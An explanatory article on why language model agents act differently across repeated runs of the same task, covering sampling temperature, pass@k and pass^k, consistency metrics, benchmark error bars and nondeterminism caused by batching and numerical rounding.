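# Run-to-run inconsistency in language model agents

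## What it means for an agent to disagree with itself

Run-to-run inconsistency is the tendency of a language model agent to act differently, and sometimes to reach a different result, when given the same task again. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit software and sort security alerts, so a difference between two attempts can change what happens to a person or an account.

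*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent. A customer asks for a refund on an order, and the agent approves it. Asked again under the same policy, the agent refuses. Over five attempts, it approves three times and refuses twice. The example is hypothetical but very clear: the facts stay the same, the two answers contradict each other, and an approval immediately triggers a payment.

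### How a run works

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt (the text that the model receives) to the final result. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, divides a run into rounds. At the start of each round, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, such as the refund policy, and a description of the available tools. The model then computes a score for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. When the output is complete, the software parses it. If the output is a valid tool call, such as querying the order database or paying a customer, the software carries it out and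 adds the result to the prompt for the next round. The ordered list of actions in a run is its trajectory.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a refund agent whose next token can be one of four, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask the customer to clarify, or deny the request. The model's raw scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each by a setting called the temperature, raises the constant *e* to the power of the result, and scales the four numbers so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 this gives about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The software then picks a token at random with these probabilities. Looking up the order is the most likely action, but the software picks a different one more than a third of the time, and two independent runs would choose different actions at this step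 about 53 times in 100.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely token rises to 87 percent, and two runs would choose different tokens at this step only about 24 times in 100. At 2, that probability falls to 45 percent, and the runs would differ about 68 times in 100. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so there is no random draw, although small numerical differences inside a commercial service can still change which token ranks first.

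In a real model, an action takes several tokens to write, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs. When a chatbot samples a different token, the customer may only see a differently worded reply, but an agent's text also instructs other software. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query selects records marked "active" in one run and records marked "active" or "pending" in another, so two nearly identical queries return different data.

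### What counts as the same input

Two runs have identical inputs when they begin with the same model version, prompt, tools, settings and starting data. The definition covers only the beginning because nobody can guarantee that later inputs will match. If one run looks up the order and the other escalates the case, their prompts differ in the second round because one contains an order record and the other a note from the support queue. Even two runs that take the same first action may get different results if a clerk updates the database, a web page changes, or the customer answers a question differently. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a rerun with live tools is not the same experiment unless the tester freezes those tools or replays their recorded outputs.

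Runs can also interfere with one another. If the first run pays a refund, the second may find the order already refunded and decline to pay again. The answers differ, but both are right because the runs started from different states. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, keeps runs independent by giving agents a fixed collection of documents that they can search and read but not change. Tests that let agents make changes need a reset between runs, which is not possible at a refund desk serving real customers. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, restores the environment to the same initial state before every run. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also gives each task a fixed starting state, and it scores the agent on the records it leaves behind, including any changes it should not have made.

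Whether two runs count as consistent also depends on which part of them a tester compares. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools, the arguments it passes to them, and the final reply. Two runs at the refund desk might call the same tools in the same order but refund different amounts. Or they might take the same actions and differ only in the final reply. Most of the evidence on agents concerns either outcome consistency (how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail) or trajectory consistency (how similar the actions or their order are).

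### Consistency, accuracy, robustness and calibration

An agent's accuracy is how often it is right, while its consistency is how much its runs on the same task agree, whether right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is 60 percent accurate. It might always succeed on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 40, so its owner can identify those 40 and give them to staff. Or it might have a 60 percent chance of success on each task, which leaves no particular set of tasks to reassign. A benchmark that reports average accuracy gives the same score in both cases.

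Robustness concerns inputs whose form changes but whose meaning doesn't, or tools that malfunction. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a travel agent program correctly books a flight to "NYC departing Friday morning" but picks the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". That program could be perfectly consistent, booking the right flight every time for the first request and the wrong one every time for the second.

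An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, stress the difference between confidence, which describes a single answer, and stability, which describes the spread of answers over many calls. An agent that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five, and reports 60 percent confidence each time, is well calibrated but badly inconsistent. If it refused the refund in all five runs with 99 percent confidence, it would be consistent, but wrong and poorly calibrated.

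Mehta sorts tasks by whether an agent's runs agree and whether the majority answer is correct. Mehta measures agreement by counting distinct action sequences, and the table below applies the same idea to final decisions. In every cell, a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy allows, and the agent handles the request five times.

| | Most runs right | Most runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
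| **Consistent** | All five runs approve the refund. | All five runs refuse it, because the agent counts a 30-day limit from the date of purchase and the policy counts it from the date of travel. |
| **Inconsistent** | Three runs approve the refund and two refuse it. | One run approves the refund and four refuse it. |

An agent that refuses a valid claim in all five runs is the table's consistently wrong case, and repeating the task does not reveal its error, a misread time limit. In the two inconsistent cases, the runs contradict one another, so even a tester who does not know the right answer can see that there is a problem. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that an agent that repeats the same wrong answer is still wrong. Mehta calls the case with three approvals "lucky", which is fair if one counts majorities, but a customer gets only one run, and two times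 in five that run ends in a refusal.

### Why variation can do harm

Suppose the airline tests its agent once, sees it approve a valid claim and puts it into service. That single success is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent with a three-in-five chance of success would usually pass the test too. If its runs are independent, such an agent gets at least one of five attempts right 99 percent of the time, but all five right only 8 percent of the time. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) calls success on at least one run any-run accuracy and success on all of them every-run accuracy. Khatchadourian argues that any-run accuracy suits programming, where a developer can keep whichever attempt works, and that financial compliance needs every-run accuracy, because an examiner who replays several past decisions expects all of them to come out as before.

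Inconsistency also means treating like cases differently. If an airline refunds one customer but not another in the same circumstances, Rabanser and colleagues note, it risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. The law takes this seriously when people do it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall Judge James Shull, who settled a hard child custody case by tossing a coin; the Virginia Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. A coin toss is objectionable whichever parent it favours. In security work, *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk by the engineer Dianhuan Lin, discusses models that classify the same activity as malicious one time and benign the next, which erodes customers' trust and may let a real attack through.

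Run-to-run variation also makes an agent's decisions harder to audit. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a bank whose agent rejects a commercial loan, and an examiner who asks six months later how the agent reached that decision. The bank would like to rerun the case, but by then the model's supplier may have updated it, and the bank may not have kept the policy text, applicant data and tool results that the agent read. Even if the bank had preserved everything, the agent might approve the loan on the second run. Khatchadourian requires the final decision to be the same in a replay, but allows the agent to reach it by a different route. Han asks for more, because the same decision does not prove that the same process produced it. A successful replay also does not show that the decision was sound, since an agent that denied every applicant would repeat its decision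 every time.

Averaging removes some kinds of variation but not others. An analyst who wants a sales forecast can run a model ten times and take the mean, but there is no mean of a deleted database and an intact one, or of a payment sent and a payment withheld. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still score well on average.

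How much these hazards matter depends on who acts on the output. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval, and act alone. When a person reviews each suggestion, inconsistency is mostly a nuisance. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same research, therefore gives such tools a reliability "discount", which ends when the agent's output is the final action.

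### When variation is harmless or useful

Many tasks have more than one good solution. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes two runs of a travel agent program, one of which books the hotel and then the flight, while the other books the flight and then the hotel. Both end with a confirmed trip. A method that compares the runs step by step counts a contradiction at each of the first two steps, although the traveller would see no difference. Low trajectory consistency is therefore not a fault in itself. (It can become one. If the hotel is non-refundable and the flight turns out to be full, the order of booking matters a good deal.)

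Some tasks also call for variety. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed plan. They also say that training for consistency may suppress the exploration through which a model finds better strategies. They let users leave trajectory consistency out of the score when it does not suit the task.

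People are inconsistent too, and it would be odd to hold software to a standard that no loan officer or judge meets. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Nandi (2026) reports that 41 percent of households in a national US panel changed their answer about their willingness to take financial risk when asked again two years later. A family's circumstances can change in two years, but in a laboratory retest after only six months, a third of people moved by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10. Experts also disagree with each other. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their legal questions from federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented, so trained lawyers had already reached both answers. Lin similarly expects a model's reversals to cluster where the evidence is incomplete or the policy ambiguous, and proposes using them to identify which policies need clarifying.

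The comparison with people is a good argument against demanding perfect repetition in hard cases. It is a much weaker argument for the refund desk, where the policy settles the answer. Courts also manage disagreement among judges by seating several on a panel and having them give written reasons.

Another objection is that the problem will vanish as agents improve, since an agent that is right in every run is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfectly accurate agents, but reply that two equally accurate agents that are less than perfect can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. In their essay, they estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy. That range is their judgement, and a person's tolerance for error will vary with how serious a mistake would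 be.

Variation in an agent's work can come from token generation, path dependence or wording. During token generation, the software may draw a different token from the same probabilities, or the probabilities themselves may shift slightly between calls. Through path dependence, an early action changes what the agent sees and does afterwards. For example, a run that begins by escalating a refund request may never read the order record on which another run bases its decision. Rewording a request can also change an agent's behaviour, even when the meaning stays the same. To distinguish that effect from ordinary run-to-run variation, a tester must also repeat the original request unchanged.

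## Measures of variation and how many runs they need

A tester who runs an agent five times on the same refund request might get approve, approve, refuse, approve, refuse. Researchers score such lists in several ways, and an agent can look dependable on one measure and erratic on another. The measures require anywhere from a handful of runs to hundreds of thousands.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

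Researchers usually write any-run accuracy over k runs as pass@k (the chance that at least one succeeds) and every-run accuracy as pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out the usual way to estimate pass@k, for programs that automatic tests can check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer service and other work in which an agent has to be right each time. (The customers in τ-bench are also language models, so its runs differ partly because the simulated customer writes different messages.)

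To estimate either measure, a tester runs the agent n times on a task and counts the c successes. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

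If an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k = 2, the runs form ten possible pairs. Three of these pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3, and nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 0.9. The tester does this for every task and averages the results. Since k cannot exceed the number of runs, five runs per task are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

Squaring the observed success rate gives a biased estimate of pass^2, meaning one that is wrong on average, and the matching shortcut for pass@2 is also biased. With the observed rate of 0.6 here, the shortcuts give 0.36 for pass^2 and 0.84 for pass@2. If an agent's true success rate is 0.6, its true pass^2 is 0.36, but the squared rate averages about 0.41 over many five-run tests. The shortcut for pass@k errs in the other direction, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that it consistently underestimates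 the true value. The formulas based on groups of runs are unbiased.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while agent B solves every task with probability 0.8. Both average 80 percent. A's pass^8 is 0.80, because all eight of its runs on a task have the same result. B's is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. On pass@8, A stays at 0.80 and B rises above 0.9999. Raising the overall average to the eighth power, instead of calculating pass^8 for each task and then averaging, would give 0.17 for both agents, which is far too low for A.

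Real agents fall between A and B. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that change data in software products, the top model averaged 74 percent, with a pass@3 of 88 percent and a pass^3 of 59 percent. An agent with the same average but an equal chance of success on every task would have had a pass@3 of about 98 percent and a pass^3 of about 40 percent.

### Outcome consistency

pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. An agent that fails a task in every run has a pass^k of zero, although its runs agree perfectly. To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of successful runs on each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average this over all tasks.

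The consistency score, (2p − 1)², can be rewritten as 1 − 4p(1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it is largest, at one quarter, when p is one half. The score is therefore 1 minus the variance as a fraction of its maximum. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, so a single failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two-thirds.

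An agent that decides by tossing a coin should score 0, since its true p is one half. But in five runs, the observed share can never be exactly one half. The agent scores 1 with probability 2/32 (all heads or all tails), 0.36 with probability 10/32 and 0.04 with probability 20/32, which averages 0.2. With K runs, the average is 1/K. Adding tasks does not remove this excess, because it affects the expected score on every task. Scores from a five-run study and a twenty-run study are therefore not directly comparable.

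The excess arises because the formula uses the biased form of the sample variance, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their definitions. The unbiased form changes the score to (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), which gives the coin-tosser an average score of 0. This corrected score equals twice the share of pairs of runs that agree, minus one.

| Successes in 5 runs | pass@2 | pass^2 | Outcome consistency | Corrected for 5 runs |
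|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A negative value for one task does no harm, because only the average over many tasks is meaningful. The correction matters a good deal for agent B. Without it, a five-run test gives a consistency of about 0.49 on average, when the true value is 0.36. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version of the paper they come from, because an earlier preprint contained a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation.

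### Comparing what the agent did

Trajectory measures compare runs only with one another, so they don't require an answer key. For example, an agent at the refund desk might produce three different runs. In run 1, it looks up the order, reads the policy and pays the refund. In run 2, it reads the policy, looks up the order and pays the refund. In run 3, it looks up the order and escalates the case.

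Rabanser and colleagues use one measure that compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order. The tester first calculates the fraction of each run's actions that belong to each type. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs is the entropy of their averaged fractions minus the average of their separate entropies. Entropy measures how widely actions are spread across types. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical fractions and 1 for runs with no action type in common. Consistency is 1 minus the divergence, averaged over all pairs of runs. Runs 1 and 2 score 1, and runs 1 and 3 score 0.40.

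Their other trajectory measure, edit distance, accounts for order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one run's list of actions into another's. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives a value between 0 and 1, and consistency is one minus that value. Turning run 1 into either run 2 or run 3 takes two edits out of a possible three, so both pairs have a consistency of 0.33. Edit distance gives a harmless swap the same score as an escalation that leaves the customer unpaid. A tester needs both measures, because comparing action frequencies distinguishes those two cases but would also give a perfect score to a run that paid first and read the policy afterwards.

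Neither measure compares the settings within an action, so *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* lines up two runs step by step and divides the number of settings they share by the number of distinct settings in either. If two runs issue a refund for the same order in the same currency but for $120 and $100, they share two of four distinct settings and score 0.5. If they call different tools at that step, they score 0. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose a weighted edit distance in which differences late in a run count more, because some exploration is normal at the start but should be over by the end. This suits a refund desk, where the payment comes last, but the tester still has to choose the weights.

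Raj and colleagues also offer a significance test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but one pair of runs that doesn't match is enough to reject that hypothesis. It is usually more useful to measure how far an agent falls short, though pairwise scores can make the evidence for this look larger than it is. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so a single odd run lowers nine scores. When *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* split its ten runs per task into halves, the tool-order scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66. That is good enough for averages over many tasks, but weak support for a claim about any one task.

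Rabanser and colleagues measure variation in time, money and computing with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They average it over the types of resource and raise *e* to the negative of that average, so that steady use scores close to 1. Five runs that cost 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cents have a coefficient of 0.14 and a score of 0.87. If the last run costs 60 cents instead, the coefficient rises to 1.03 and the score falls to 0.36. They include only successful runs, since a failed run may use few resources only because it gave up early.

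### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one action is much more common than the others. Suppose a trading agent holds its position in 80 percent of its decisions, buys in 10 percent and sells in 10 percent. Two independent runs would both hold in 64 percent of decisions (0.8 × 0.8), both buy in 1 percent and both sell in 1 percent, so they would agree on 66 percent of decisions by chance.

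Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the runs fill. If two runs of this agent agree on 85 percent of decisions, they are 19 points above chance, out of a possible 34:

(0.85 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.56

Statisticians call this statistic kappa. The drop from 0.85 to 0.56 reflects a real weakness. If every disagreement is between holding and trading, both runs hold in 72.5 percent of cases and make the same trade in 12.5 percent. They therefore agree in only 45 percent of the cases that move money, which are those where at least one run trades.

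Correcting for chance agreement is unreliable when an agent rarely or never varies its action. If the agent always holds, chance agreement is 100 percent and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. If it holds 99 percent of the time, a few decisions can change kappa substantially. A careful study reports raw agreement, kappa and how often the agent took each action.

The score also depends on the choice of baseline. The corrected outcome consistency score in the table above is also a chance-corrected agreement, and it gives agent B 0.36 with a coin toss as the baseline. If the baseline is instead an agent that succeeds at random 80 percent of the time, B scores 0, because its runs agree no more than chance predicts. Both scores are correct. The 0.36 reflects that B's runs usually succeed together, while the 0 means that knowing which tasks B solved on one run doesn't help predict which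 it will solve on the next.

### Separating tasks, wordings and runs

Results in a benchmark vary because some tasks are harder than others, because a task's wording can help or hinder, and because runs differ even when nothing else does. The law of total variance divides the variation among these sources, and the parts add up exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to tasks and runs. With wordings included, it becomes:

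total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between wordings of a task + average variance between runs of a wording

Suppose half of the airline's test requests are easy and half are hard, and each comes in a formal and a casual wording. The agent succeeds on easy requests with probability 1 in the formal wording and 0.8 in the casual one. On hard requests, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2.

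| Source | How it arises | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Easy requests average 0.9 and hard ones 0.4, against 0.65 overall | 0.0625 | 27% |
| Wordings | Each wording is 0.1 from the average on easy requests and 0.2 on hard ones | 0.0250 | 11% |
| Runs | p(1 − p), averaged over the four combinations | 0.1400 | 62% |
| Total | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 | 100% |

A tester who ran each wording only once and attributed all the variation within a task to wording would put wording's share of the total at 73 percent, when it is actually 11 percent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a single run per wording and attributed up to half of a model's variance to changes in wording. They state that this is an upper bound because it includes run-to-run noise.

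The split also depends on what the tester scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in the originality of ideas, but 34 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in originality and only 4 percent in number.

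Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between tasks. It is 1 for agent A, whose results depend entirely on the task, and 0 for agent B. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues used only five runs.

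The intraclass correlation is a poor measure of consistency on its own, because it depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeded 99 percent of the time on every task would score 0, even though its results would rarely vary between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can mean that the tasks are too alike in difficulty. Reporting the variance between runs alongside the correlation is safer, as they also advise.

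### Error bars for a benchmark score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score a tester measured and the one that unlimited testing would give. With enough tasks, a range of about two standard errors either side captures the true value 95 percent of the time. For n independent tasks with K runs each, Miller's analysis gives:

standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n]

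Adding tasks reduces both parts, but adding runs reduces only one. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent C comes from one of Miller's examples, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | 20 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (same 80 tasks every time) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent B (0.8 on every task) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
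| Agent C (anything from 0 to 1) | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Repeating A's tasks wastes money if the aim is to estimate its average. A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. Ten runs of each of 100 tasks would then count as 1,000 observations, and A's standard error would appear to be 1.3 points instead of 4. Miller warns against this. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula early in their paper, but the formula they later use to plan tests separates the variance between tasks from the variance within them. It gives a lower standard error when a fixed number of runs is spread over more tasks. For 400 runs, with five times as much variance between tasks as within them, they calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

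Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, an agent like C would always give its more likely answer, so it would get each true-or-false question right every time or wrong every time. Miller shows that the variance between tasks then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. C's standard error would stay at 5 points no matter how many times the tester ran it.

The wording of requests adds an error that more tasks cannot remove. If every request in a benchmark follows the same template, and that template happens to suit the agent, a thousand requests will share the same advantage. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer formula in which this part of the variance shrinks only as the number of wordings increases. The formula also accounts for the choice of model that grades the answers. In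 Messing's safety and political ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety test, most of the variance came from the graders, and extra runs made little difference. Those tests scored single responses, however, and a long agent run has many more chances to go wrong.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If ten refund requests all depend on the same policy paragraph, an agent that misreads it will probably fail all ten. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times larger.

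Miller bases error bars on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects that language model tests often have too few tasks, and tasks too closely related, for this to hold. For example, if an agent solves all of 30 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though its true success rate is still uncertain. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, or classical methods that suit small samples. The objection is often stronger for agent benchmarks, because agents are expensive to run and the task sets are small. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

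### Comparing two agents

Additional runs are much more useful when a tester compares two agents on the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so taking the difference in their scores on each task cancels much of the variation in difficulty but leaves the noise between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run noise was usually the larger part of the remaining variation. On a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points before the gap was statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

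In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculated how many runs are needed to compare two agents. They ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks, and an agent's overall score typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from run to run. The number of full runs needed per agent is roughly 16 times the square of that standard deviation, divided by the square of the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement nine, and a 1-point improvement 36.

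These figures apply only to those 500 tasks. Wang points out that the spread between repeated scores leaves out the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. One of the coding agents solved about 34 percent of the tasks. For a single run, the full standard error of such a score is about 2.1 points, and only half of the variance comes from differences between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points, whereas counting only the spread between runs would give 0.5. The 0.5 figure is correct only when the tester cares about exactly those tasks, as an airline might if it tested its agent on every request it allows.

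To measure run noise on a fixed set of tasks, Wang recommends computing the variance between runs on each task and then averaging, which is more precise than comparing a few overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimates based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions. The method needs no extra runs, provided that the tester has kept the result of every run on each task.

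### Rare failures

Suppose an agent pays the wrong customer in 1 percent of its runs. Five test runs will all be clean 95 percent of the time, and a hundred will all be clean 37 percent of the time. If the failure rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs. For more than about 30 runs, this limit is close to 3/n, so a hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent. For five runs the approximation is too rough, and the exact limit is 45 percent.

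Spreading the runs over many tasks helps less than the total number of runs implies. Five clean runs on each of 100 refund requests suggest a failure rate of at most 0.6 percent, but that limit is valid only if every request carries the same risk. Suppose the agent always fails on an unusual 2 percent of requests, such as those with two passengers of the same name. A random sample of 100 requests has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case running the same sample again will not reveal the fault.

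Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the US standards agency to recommend that testers publish the worst outcomes and the range of severity alongside the mean, because the mean can hide the worst failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Confirming this by testing alone would require 3,000 runs without a failure at the lower level and 300,000 at the higher.

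## Why the same settings do not return the same text

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the token scores can still change slightly between calls, depending on how the provider runs the model.

### Deliberate randomness

The formula that turns a model's scores for the candidate tokens into probabilities is called softmax. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, and T is the temperature, then:

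probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose the airline's agent is about to write its decision, and only three tokens are plausible: "approve" with a score of 2.0, "refuse" with 1.9 and "escalate" with 0.5.

| Temperature | Approve | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 42.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.7 | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% |

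The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 almost eliminates "escalate", which is 1.5 points behind the top option, but the model still picks "refuse", which is only 0.1 behind, more than a quarter of the time. When scores are this close, the choice keeps varying between runs unless the temperature is very low.

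At temperature zero, the model always picks the option with the highest score, so a small rounding error can reverse a close decision. Suppose an error lowers the score for "approve" by 0.06 and raises the score for "refuse" by the same amount. At temperature 1, the chance of approval might fall from 47.0 to 44.3 percent, which nobody would notice, but at temperature zero the same error would reduce it from 100 percent to zero.

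Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, does not prevent this. The software then draws the same random numbers in every run, but the probabilities can still change. In one common method, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves the refund if the number is below 0.470. The rounding error lowers the cutoff to 0.443, so a run with the same seed changes its decision if the number falls between the two cutoffs, which happens about 3 times in 100.

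### Rounding and batching

Scores change because computers round numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again when 0.0027 is added. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

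A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and its hardware does not always add them in the same order. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that the usual explanation for this, given by Yuan and colleagues, was mostly wrong. In that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores and adds their results as they arrive, so the order depends on which core finishes first. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time, and in the calculations that produce a token, the order of addition typically does not depend on which core finishes first.

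According to the essay, the cause is batching. Servers process requests from many users together because this is cheaper. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The server would return the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests. But a customer's request may share a batch with 3 others at midnight and 60 at noon, and the customer can't control the batch size and usually has no record of it.

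Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions. The most common appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, and the difference would hardly matter to a reader. But the experiment used a single prompt and counted any difference in the text, so it does not show how often the substance of an answer changes.

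In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 grade-school maths problems at temperature zero and changed only the load on the server, sending 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, or all at once. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems (60 percent) and the final answer on 33 (2.5 percent). With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 (37 percent) and the final answer on 16 (1.2 percent). Overall accuracy barely changed, staying between 93.7 and 94.0 percent for the Qwen model.

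Users of commercial services had noticed the problem before engineers explained it. In 2024 tests of five models on eight tasks, with ten runs each, accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between runs despite settings meant to prevent variation. Newer services still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that 50 runs of each of three coding prompts on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models at temperature zero produced between 3 and 21 distinct programs, depending on the model and prompt. The differences were cosmetic, such as variable names, spacing and the phrasing of comments.

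### Number formats and different machines

A rounding error changes the text only if the leading tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one machine setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. They found that near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so there are many points where one can occur.

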